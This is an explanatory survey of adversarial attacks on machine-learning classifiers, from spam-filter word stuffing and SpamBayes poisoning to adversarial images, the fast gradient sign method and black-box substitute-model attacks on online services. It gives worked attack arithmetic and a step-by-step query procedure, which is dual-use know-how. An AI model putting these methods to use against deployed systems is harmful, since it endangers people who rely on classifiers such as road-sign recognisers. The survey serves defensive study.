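# Adversarial attacks that make AI models misclassify inputs, and the security of the AI data pipeline

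## How a classifier decides, and how misleading it differs from a data breach

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input or training data that makes the model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign an input to one of a set of classes. For example, a classifier might label an email as spam or legitimate, a program as malware or harmless, or a photograph as one of several types of road sign. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,354 papers on the subject posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

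In many of these attacks, the model gives a wrong answer even though nobody has broken into the system. The software runs as its developers wrote it, and the stored files are unchanged.

Suppose a car maker wants a road-sign recogniser. Its software gathers street photographs from the web, workers label the sign in each one (stop, give way, speed limit), and a program shrinks every picture to the same size. The company trains a model on the labelled pictures and installs it in its cars. There the model classifies frames from a camera, and the car brakes or keeps its speed according to the result. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early attempt to organise the field, uses a similar system as an illustration and traces it from the metal sign at the roadside to the movement of the car.

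### From pixels to scores

A model receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A greyscale pixel is one number, usually between 0 for black and 255 for white, and a colour pixel is three. The simplest classifier, a linear one, computes a score for each class by multiplying each number by a weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant called the bias. Each class has its own weights and bias, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

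Stanford's computer-vision course CS231n (2025) uses the example of a four-pixel picture, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, that must be classified as a cat, dog or ship. The dog weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the dog bias is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score is −96.8 and the ship score is 60.75 (the slide has 61.95, which omits the bias). Dog has the highest score, so the classifier labels the picture "dog". The calculation doesn't depend on what the classes mean, so the same arithmetic would choose between a stop sign and a speed-limit sign.

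A modern recogniser is a neural network. It has many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, and may have millions of weights. A final step usually converts the network's scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Each possible photograph can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each pixel value. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. Linear classifiers have flat boundaries, which University of Washington's *Lecture 3* calls "hyperplanes cutting up space," while the boundaries of a neural network bend. An attacker has to push the photograph across a boundary to change the model's answer.

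It is hard to make the classifier label the four-pixel picture a ship. The dog score leads the ship score by 377.15, and changing all four pixels by one brightness level, each in the direction that helps the ship most, narrows the lead by just 4.75. Even an all-black picture, the limit of such changes, still scores as a dog. But a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size the Stanford course uses for its exercises, has 3,072 values. If the weights were on average as large as those in the example, changing every value by one level would shift the balance by about 3,650 points, nearly ten times the dog's lead. Real weights and leads are different, but the score still has a term for every value in the picture, so thousands of changes too faint for a person to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

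### What training adjusts

The weights usually start as random numbers, so the first scores are useless. Training measures how bad they are with the loss, a number that is high when the scores disagree with the label and low when they agree. A common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. If the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3.

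Written out, with θ for all the weights together, x for a picture, y for its label and h_θ(x) for the model's output, training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over the n training pictures small:

(1/n) × Σ loss(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

There are too many combinations of weights to try them all, so the training program computes the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program moves every weight a small step against its slope, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times. Then the developers freeze the weights and measure accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled pictures not used in training.

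An attacker who has the model can adapt this training procedure to find pictures the model will get wrong. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture instead. For each pixel value, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which a small change would increase the loss, and the attacker changes the pixels in that direction.

High accuracy offers less protection against these attacks than one might expect. As Papernot and colleagues explain, the guarantees in learning theory cover only *average* loss and assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A model can be right on nearly every photograph in ordinary traffic and still be wrong on a great many that it would almost never receive unless an attacker looked for them.

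### Where an attacker can act

The data pipeline is the path data takes through the system, and the car maker's has three stages. During ingestion, the company collects, labels, stores and resizes photographs. Training uses them to set the model's weights. During inference, the finished model processes new inputs, in this case frames from a car's camera.

At ingestion, an attacker can put misleading photographs on a website that the company's software visits, corrupt the labels, tamper with the stored files, or exploit the program that shrinks the pictures. During training, the attacker can target the code and the weights. Papernot and colleagues call tampering with the learning algorithm "logic corruption" and consider anyone who can do it very powerful and hard to stop. A company that starts from someone else's model is exposed to the same tampering without knowing it. At inference, the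 attacker can alter the roadside sign or, with access to the car's electronics, the digital image on its way from the camera to the model.

An evasion attack happens at inference and uses an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model misclassifies it although a person would still classify it correctly. For example, researchers have put stickers on real stop signs that made a recogniser output "speed limit", although drivers could still recognise the signs. A poisoning attack inserts or alters training data. A poisoned photograph may enter at ingestion, affect the model during training and cause the first wrong answer months later on the road. In one type of poisoning, the backdoor, the model learns to respond to a chosen pattern, the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature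 that require control of both the training data and the later input, because someone has to show the trigger to the finished model.

The word "targeted" means different things for evasion and poisoning. In a targeted evasion attack, the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model should give, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. In an untargeted one, any wrong answer will do. Untargeted attacks are easier, and for a car they may be bad enough, because it will not brake if the recogniser takes a stop sign for a parking sign. Targeted poisoning aims at a few chosen inputs, for instance one particular junction, and leaves the rest alone, while indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse at everything.

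Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its weights and training data. In a black-box attack, they see only its outputs or have no access at all. Many real cases lie between the two, and not everyone defines the terms this way. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a joint catalogue by Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) count an attack as white-box if the attacker knows just the algorithm. Researchers study the full white-box case mainly to find out how a system holds up against the strongest attacker, but it can also be realistic. Papernot and colleagues point out that companies ship compressed models on smartphones, where reverse engineering may recover the internals, and a model inside a car that anyone can buy is similarly exposed. An attacker who doesn't have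 the model can train a substitute, make an adversarial example against it, and hope that the example transfers, meaning that it also fools the original.

### Measuring the change

An attacker who could replace the whole photograph would prove nothing by getting a different answer. Experiments therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, the largest change to an input that the attacker is allowed, and the budget means something only together with a way of measuring size. Three are common:

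- The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The ℓ2 measure adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the square root of the total.
- The ℓ0 measure counts how many values changed at all, whatever the amount.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 measures can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. In the picture with 3,072 values, a faint haze that shifts every value by 8 levels has an ℓ∞ size of 8 and an ℓ2 size of about 443. A speck that shifts only four values, but by 200 levels each, has an ℓ∞ size of 200 and an ℓ2 size of 400. The speck is therefore 25 times as large as the haze by ℓ∞, but smaller by ℓ2. A claim that a model withstands changes "up to ε" applies only to the measure used, and a model that withstands haze may still fail on specks.

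None of the three measures reflects how noticeable a change is to a person. A sticker on a road sign is a large change by ℓ∞, but drivers see stickers and graffiti on signs every day and ignore them.

### A stolen database and a sticker on a sign

Misleading a classifier is different from stealing its data, though people new to these attacks tend to confuse the two. When Siva Kumar and colleagues tried out their catalogue of failures on software developers and lawyers, both groups often matched the failures to familiar attacks such as data exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a system. For the road-sign recogniser, exfiltration would mean a thief copying the company's image database. A sticker on a stop sign can make the recogniser misread the sign without anyone copying data.

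Security specialists sort attacks by which of three properties they break. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means data and outputs are correct and free of tampering. Availability means the system works when its users need it. The theft breaks confidentiality, and the sticker is an integrity violation because it makes the system's output wrong.

Altered inputs are not obviously attacks on integrity. Siva Kumar and colleagues list them as such, but define integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system, and a sticker modifies no part of the system. Papernot and colleagues avoid this problem by tying integrity to the model's outputs. Their definition fits the case better, because the sticker leaves every file in the car intact but makes the model's answer wrong.

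A data thief has to get past some barrier, and the survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) gives stolen hardware, stolen passwords and phishing emails as typical ways. An attacker who misleads a classifier with a sticker on a road sign has to reach the sign, but does not have to break into the camera, which is meant to take in whatever is on the road. Siva Kumar and colleagues judge that seven of the eleven deliberate attacks in their catalogue involve no breach of access or authorisation in the traditional technical sense. The seven include altered inputs, altered physical objects and poisoning.

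The two attacks also cause different losses. After the theft, the company still has its photographs and the cars drive as well as before, but an outsider now has the pictures, including any faces and number plates in them, and the labels that the company paid for. The sticker exposes no confidential data, but it makes the classifier give a wrong answer at one junction. If that answer makes cars halt, the attack also reduces availability. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack that blocks a highway by forcing autonomous vehicles to stop immediately.

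Logs and checksums, the usual tools of an investigation, do little to detect the sticker attack. A checksum, or its stronger form, a cryptographic hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A checksum does not detect the theft either, because copying a file does not change it, but a log of who read the database may well show an unusual download. After the sticker attack, the hashes of the model and of every training photograph are still correct, and the car's log, if it keeps one, shows an ordinary frame followed by an ordinary prediction.

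Poisoning falls in between, and whether security measures catch it depends on when the data was altered. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends hashes, digital signatures and a tamper-proof record of provenance (where data came from and what was done to it afterwards). These measures catch an attacker who alters a photograph after the company has stored it. If the photograph was already misleading when it arrived, the hash will match the misleading version. According to the guidance, material gathered by a web crawler has no earlier, trusted version to hash.

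A data breach and a misled classifier tend to harm different people. A theft of images harms the people who appear in them and the company that owns them, and the harm can last for years because nobody can recall the copies. A misread stop sign endangers people in the car or on the crossing, who may have no connection with the data. Poisoning can also harm strangers. In one experiment in the Microsoft and Harvard catalogue, researchers attacked a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin from patient records. Malicious samples at a rate of 8 per cent changed the dose by 75 per cent for half of the patients.

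An access log may reveal a theft, or the pictures may turn up for sale. Finding the sticker requires someone to notice a car behaving oddly and compare the recorded frame with the model's output, which is possible only if the car recorded the frame. Routine monitoring is of limited use. The NSA guidance suggests that a slow decline in a model's accuracy is probably natural drift in the data, while an abrupt one points to an attacker. That rule of thumb suits indiscriminate poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues also consider usually visible in a model's performance figures. It works poorly for the sticker and for poisoning aimed at a single junction, because so few errors among millions of correct readings barely change the model's average accuracy.

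After a break-in, the company can close the hole by updating the software or replacing the stolen passwords, although it can't undo the theft of the pictures. With the sticker, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Peeling it off leaves the decision boundary unchanged, and another pattern on another sign may cross it. Retraining the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels helps, but usually makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. Vassilev and colleagues point out that mathematicians can often prove a modern cryptographic algorithm secure under stated conditions, whereas no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and most defences are in use because they seem to work. Microsoft's procedures reflect the difference. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a separate guide for triaging machine-learning flaws, to supplement the scale the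 company already used for traditional vulnerabilities.

### Where the two overlap

The same person may steal the data and make the sticker. A thief with the image database can train a substitute recogniser on it and test stickers against that substitute until one works, without sending the real system any suspicious queries. Papernot and colleagues call reading the training data the simplest and arguably weakest attack on training, but it is valuable because it enables later attacks. A thief who takes the model's weights is in an even stronger position and can mount a white-box attack.

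An attacker can sometimes get a working copy of a model without stealing a file. In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to a model that a company offers online and reconstructs its behaviour from the answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a case in which researchers recovered a credit-risk model from the online service BigML with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. That model was small, so the figure is a poor guide to extracting a large neural network. Vassilev and colleagues report that an exact copy is impossible and that attackers aim for one that performs about as well. They add that extraction is often a step towards a stronger attack, so keeping a model secret has some value as a defence against evasion.

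Poisoning, too, can begin with an ordinary break-in, such as when an intruder gets write access to the car maker's storage and swaps labels there. The attack on the model is new, but the intruder gets in by familiar means, so passwords, access controls and hashes all help. Tampering with a ready-made model belongs in the same category, and the Microsoft and Harvard catalogue counts it as a violation of access. It cites a study of models published for Caffe, a software framework for neural networks. One model's hash did not match the published value, which is a warning that someone may have changed the file, and 22 models had no published hash for users to check against.

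Some attacks on models do expose private data, and they don't require a break-in either. Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training set. If the training set is a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record is in it reveals their diagnosis. Model inversion works backwards from a model's outputs towards the data behind them. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers started with a person's name and access to a face-recognition model, and produced a portrait that let paid volunteers pick the person out of a line-up with 95 per cent accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious, saying that inversion yields an image typical of its class and cannot directly recover the training pictures. In face recognition each class is a person, so a typical image still shows what that person looks like, whereas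 the same attack on the road-sign recogniser would produce a typical stop sign.

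## 2004–2015: From spam filters to image classifiers

By 2004, spammers were already running evasion attacks for profit. Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, had worked well at first. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers then learned to fool it by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and how they found new tricks each time the filters were repaired.

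### Innocent words in a spam message

A naive Bayes filter is a linear classifier that works on words instead of pixels. During training, it measures how frequently each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the first frequency to the second, so it is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. To classify a new message, the filter adds up the weights of its words and a constant that reflects how much of all mail is spam, and it blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The filter is called "naive" because adding the weights assumes that words occur independently of each other, even though words such as "free" and "prize" tend to occur together.

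Here is a small filter with invented figures:

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| winner | 5% | 0.5% | +2.3 |
| free | 20% | 4% | +1.6 |
| prize | 4% | 1% | +1.4 |
| click | 12% | 4% | +1.1 |
| aardvark | 0.02% | 0.01% | +0.7 |
| the | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| thanks | 5% | 15% | −1.1 |
| attached | 2% | 10% | −1.6 |
| meeting | 0.5% | 5% | −2.3 |

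Suppose half of all mail is spam, which makes the constant zero, and the owner sets the threshold at 2 because losing a real email is worse than seeing an unwanted one. The message "Winner! Click for your free prize" scores 2.3 + 1.1 + 1.6 + 1.4 = 6.4, so the filter blocks it. The spammer has to lower the score by 4.4. Adding "the" changes nothing, and "aardvark" raises the score to 7.1. Adding "meeting" lowers it to 4.1, and "attached" lowers it to 2.5, which is still too high. Adding "thanks" lowers it to 1.4, and the message reaches the inbox. A line such as "Thanks for the meeting, notes attached" under the offer is enough, and the recipient can still read the offer.

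Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest as a game. The spammer gains from each spam message that gets through and loses something with each change to it. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, most of all from blocking legitimate mail. The spammer's best move is to bring the score under the threshold with the smallest total loss, as long as that loss is less than the gain from a delivered message. If every added word carries the same loss, the spammer adds words in order, starting with the one with the most negative weight, as in the example.

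The owner can anticipate this move. For each incoming message x′, the improved filter considers which spam messages x the spammer would have turned into exactly x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the spammer would send as x′

A message that sits just below the threshold and contains the most innocent words in the filter's vocabulary therefore starts to look suspicious.

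Dalvi and colleagues compared ordinary naive Bayes with an improved filter on mail from a linguistics list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481, while the improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. The improved filter did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, compared with 408 for ordinary naive Bayes.

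This recovery depended on the generous assumptions that the filter's owner knew the spammer's costs, and that the spammer knew every weight in the filter but didn't know the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides play many rounds in which the spammer could add words, the game never reached a stable state. The filter began to count the innocent words the spammer added as signs of spam, the spammer stopped using them, and the filter went back to treating them as innocent.

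Spammers rarely have the filter's table of word weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well a spammer could do without it. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but training sets the maximum entropy filter's weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

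Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were much more common in news reports or newsgroup posts than in spam worked far better. With the best choice of texts, the spammer needed 112 words against the naive Bayes filter and 149 against the maximum entropy filter.

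A spammer with an email account behind the filter can also send test messages. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and changes it one word at a time into spam until the filter blocks it. That message lies just above the threshold, so the spammer can add single dictionary words to it and note which ones get it through. With a few thousand test messages, this black-box attack reduced the number of words needed to 59 for naive Bayes and 20 for maximum entropy. A longer search for the strongest words reduced the numbers to 29 and 9 but took more than 60,000 test messages.

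Maximum entropy was the better filter by the usual measure, missing 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes when both were set to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail, but it was easier to fool with test messages. The word with its most negative weight could move a typical blocked message more than 60 per cent of the way to the score needed to reach the inbox, compared with 13 per cent for naive Bayes.

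Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. After they retrained the filters on messages with added words, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spammer in this test kept using the old word list, and Lowd and Meek could only hope that owners would retrain their filters faster than spammers found new words.

### Poisoned mail and worm traffic

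Attackers can also poison a spam filter's training data by sending it messages, because filters are retrained on the mail they receive. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an early experiment in which poisoning biased a filter towards classifying messages as spam, so it flagged more legitimate mail.

Systems that learn to recognise computer worms are vulnerable in the same way. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) attacked one called Polygraph in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*. A polymorphic worm rewrites most of its code each time it spreads, but a few bytes usually have to stay the same for the break-in to work. Polygraph finds byte sequences that recur in suspicious network traffic and turns them into signatures that a firewall can use to block the worm. Its designers reported that it still worked when 80 per cent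 of the suspicious traffic was harmless noise.

Perdisci and colleagues designed a worm that sends a decoy with every attack. The decoy shares some random strings with that copy of the worm but lacks the essential bytes. When Polygraph groups the traffic, it favours shared strings that are rare in normal traffic, so it tends to pair each copy of the worm with its own decoy. The resulting signature describes the random strings, so it doesn't match the next copy.

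Polygraph can also produce a Bayes signature, which adds up scores for byte sequences much as a spam filter does for words. To corrupt it, the attackers put overlapping fragments of a string fairly common in ordinary web requests, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", in the decoys. Each fragment gets its own score, so an ordinary request containing the whole string can outscore the worm. In one test, the highest threshold that still caught every worm also blocked 11.74 per cent of normal traffic.

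With one decoy per worm, half of the suspicious traffic was noise, and the attack spoiled the Bayes signature in at least 90 per cent of runs. But Polygraph produces three types of signature, and a defender needs only one that works. All three failed together in 44.4 per cent of runs with one choice of strings and in 20 per cent with another. These results don't support the paper's statement that 50 per cent noise could defeat Polygraph "a majority of the times". With two decoys per worm, the figures rose to 62.2 and 85 per cent respectively. Perdisci and colleagues had to write their own version of Polygraph because the original software was not public.

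In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed that an attacker could seriously damage a spam filter by controlling only 1 per cent of its training data. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends emails that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words, and the victim correctly labels them as spam. Once SpamBayes is retrained on these emails, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam.

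The effect on a single word follows from the formula for its raw score, which runs from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (spam):

score(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain the word w. Suppose there are 5,000 of each, and the word "quarterly" occurs in ten legitimate emails and no spam, so its score is 0. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word to the training set as spam raises the score to 505,000 / (505,000 + 51,010), or about 0.91.

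In the experiment, 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000 messages made SpamBayes misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. Each attack email contained 90,000 common newsgroup words. A spammer gains from this if the victim gives up and switches the filter off. The attack was less subtle than its 1 per cent share of messages suggests, because the emails were so long. When attack emails made up 2 per cent of messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

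A more focused version of the attack aims at one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and uses words that the attacker guesses it will contain. With 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30 per cent of the words changed the classification of 60 per cent of the targeted emails. (The paper gives the attack's share as 16 per cent of the original mail, but 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000.)

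Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that trains small filters with and without each new email and rejects any email that makes the results much worse. In a preliminary test, it caught all the emails stuffed with dictionary words and rejected no ordinary spam. It couldn't tell the focused attack from ordinary spam, because that attack does its damage only when the target email arrives, and the test set may contain nothing like that email.

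### Photographs that look unchanged

In 2013, two groups applied evasion attacks to more complicated classifiers. One group found changes that people could hardly see, unlike three extra words in an email.

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines and neural networks, whose decision boundaries can be curved. They used the gradient of the classifier's score to change the input in small steps that made it look less malicious, instead of searching for good words. They evaded detectors of malicious PDF files this way, even though they only allowed themselves to add content to a file. They also caused a classifier to label a handwritten 3 as a 7.

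Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked with photographs and introduced the term "adversarial example". A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), credits them with the first attack on deep neural network image classifiers. They looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign picture x to a class l of their choice. Solving that exactly is hard, so they searched for the r that minimises

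c × |r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small, and the second is low when the network gives class l a high probability. The number c sets the balance between the two, and they tried different values until they had a small change that still produced the wrong answer.

Szegedy and colleagues report that, by altering pictures slightly, they could make every network they studied misclassify every picture they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

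Random changes of the same size as adversarial ones are almost harmless. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 in size reduced the networks' accuracy to zero. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person, a network still got 51 per cent of them right.

These results surprised people because the networks had done so well on the usual test. Two of the digit networks misclassified none of their training digits and less than 2 per cent of new ones. Researchers generally assumed that such a network would at least be reliable on images very close to one it classified correctly, since a tiny change doesn't turn one object into another. Szegedy and colleagues found a misclassified image that close every time. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens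 and Szegedy (2014) compared what the algorithms had built to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it, and argued that classifiers with excellent test results were "not learning the true underlying concepts".

Adversarial examples made for one network could also cause errors in networks trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples made for a network trained on one half caused error rates of between 5 and 8 per cent in networks trained on the other, not far above the usual 2 per cent. When the researchers enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1, the error rate rose to between 22 and 50 per cent, while random noise of the same size left it below 3 per cent.

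### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues' search was slow because it had to solve an optimisation problem for every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single calculation.

Let g₁ to gₙ be the slopes in the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture's n pixel values. If the attacker changes the picture x by a small amount η, the loss rises by approximately

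g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each ηᵢ can be anything between −ε and +ε. Each term in the sum can therefore be maximised separately. If the slope is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The size of the slope doesn't matter, because saving on one pixel leaves no more to spend on another. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

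If the loss has slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 for three pixel values, and each value can change by at most 0.01, then changing them by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.008. A network's software can compute all the slopes in one pass.

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then applied the method with ε = 0.007, about one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The researchers hadn't chosen "gibbon" as the target, because in this form the method only moves a picture away from its correct class. A system that rejects low-confidence answers would have accepted the wrong label, because the network was far more confident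 in it than in the right one.

The method worked on whole test sets too. On MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9 per cent wrong. A maxout network, a type of neural network then among the best on this task, got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. On small colour photographs with ε = 0.1, another maxout network got 87.15 per cent wrong. The changes to the digits were visible and much larger than the change to the panda, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that people read such digits without difficulty.

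### Why small changes add up

At first, nobody had a good explanation for adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they might be like the rational numbers, extremely rare yet close to every point. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. The limits for its eight layers multiply to about 790,000. As they point out, a high limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a low enough one would rule them out.

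Others blamed the complicated, non-linear behaviour of deep networks, or overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the opposite view, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In a linear classifier, the slopes of the score are simply the weights. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the attacker can therefore move the score by up to

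ε × m × n

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and the attacker changes each input by 1/255, which is one brightness step, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this is enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from 95 to 5 per cent.

The direction of each small change is essential. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than when every change pushes the score the same way. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, so with the same weights and the same change per pixel, its score would move by 0.03 even if the attacker chose every sign correctly. This is consistent with the much larger changes allowed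 in the digit experiments.

The formula also explains some earlier results. When Lowd and Meek forced their maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights, the spammer needed 60 to 100 per cent more words to evade it. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar effect in linear digit classifiers. A very strong penalty on large weights more than doubled the distortion that an attack needed, from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the error rate on ordinary test digits from 7.4 to 20 per cent.

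Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers keep neural networks nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. When they moved an image of a digit along the attack direction, the maxout network's scores changed almost linearly, and it gave the same wrong answer over a wide range. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are rare, scattered points. It also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, because an example in a broad misclassified region is more likely to fool a second model whose boundary is slightly different.

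To test this further, they gave adversarial digits made for the maxout network to a linear model and an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to patterns it has stored. When the linear model and the maxout network both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3 per cent. A separate attack aimed at the RBF network itself caused errors on 55.4 per cent of the digits, but the network's average confidence in those errors was only 1.2 per cent.

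Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two rival explanations. The first was that each network has its own quirks. If so, averaging several networks should cancel them out, but an average of twelve still misclassified 91.1 per cent of the altered digits. The second was that classifiers learn only to separate classes, not what a real digit looks like. A model trained to represent the digits themselves should then resist the attack, but the one they tested misclassified 97.5 per cent.

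Goodfellow and colleagues concede that the linear explanation doesn't account for all of the maxout network's errors, or for all of those that transfer to other models. The total effect of many small input changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the average weight stays the same size, and a model for larger pictures may well have smaller weights. The straight-line approximation also becomes less accurate further from the original picture, so later attacks took many small gradient steps instead of one large one.

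Networks also don't have to be nearly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a large enough network could in principle represent a function that resists such changes, but ordinary training doesn't require it to. The formula takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people don't notice. Researchers later proposed that many of these patterns are "non-robust features", which help predict the correct class in ordinary pictures but can easily be reversed by an attacker.

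## 2016–2018: Altered physical objects and models the attacker cannot inspect

In 2016, there were two good reasons to doubt that adversarial examples mattered outside the laboratory. First, the fast gradient sign method needs the model's weights to compute a gradient, and companies keep their weights secret. Second, the method produces a digital file, but an attacker at the roadside can change only the sign, not the file that the car's camera records. A change of one or two brightness levels per pixel might be lost when the image is printed and then photographed on the street. Over the next two years, researchers addressed the first doubt more thoroughly than the second.

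### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who sees only a model's labels can still train a copy and attack that. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, proceeded as follows:

1. The attacker collects a few inputs of the kind the target model handles. For a digit recogniser, ten handwritten examples of each digit are enough.
2. The attacker picks a type of network that suits the task.
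3. The attacker sends the pictures to the target and records its labels.
4. The attacker trains the substitute on the labelled pictures.
5. The attacker makes one new picture from each existing one, adds the new pictures to the collection, and returns to step 3.

After a few rounds, the attacker applies the fast gradient sign method to the substitute and sends the resulting pictures to the target.

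Step 5 keeps the number of queries low. Random noise was useless as training material, so Papernot and colleagues made each new picture with the formula

x_new = x + λ × sign(gradient of the substitute's score for the target's label, with respect to x)

and usually set λ to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The substitute's output changes fastest in this direction, so a label from the target is especially informative there. Each round doubles the collection, and 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

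For the first test, the researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company whose online service trained networks on customers' data. The resulting network classified 94.97 per cent of digits correctly, and the researchers could see only the labels it assigned. They then drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and started the attack from those. Their substitute was only 67 per cent accurate, but MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72 per cent of the adversarial digits they made with it. When they started from 150 digits in the MNIST test set instead, the substitute reached 81.2 per cent accuracy and MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial digits. The attack could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white. The changes were visible, but the researchers judged that people could still read the digits.

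Models trained by Amazon and Google did no better. With only 800 queries and a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) as the substitute, adversarial digits fooled Amazon's model 96.19 per cent of the time and Google's 88.94 per cent. With 2,000 queries and a more selective choice of pictures, the rate for Google rose to 97.72 per cent.

A substitute can be useful without being accurate. Papernot and colleagues also trained a recogniser for 43 German traffic signs on their own computer and attacked it using three substitutes. At ε = 0.3, between 64.24 and 69.03 per cent of the adversarial signs transferred. The least accurate substitute, which classified 60.12 per cent of signs correctly, did at least as well as the other two.

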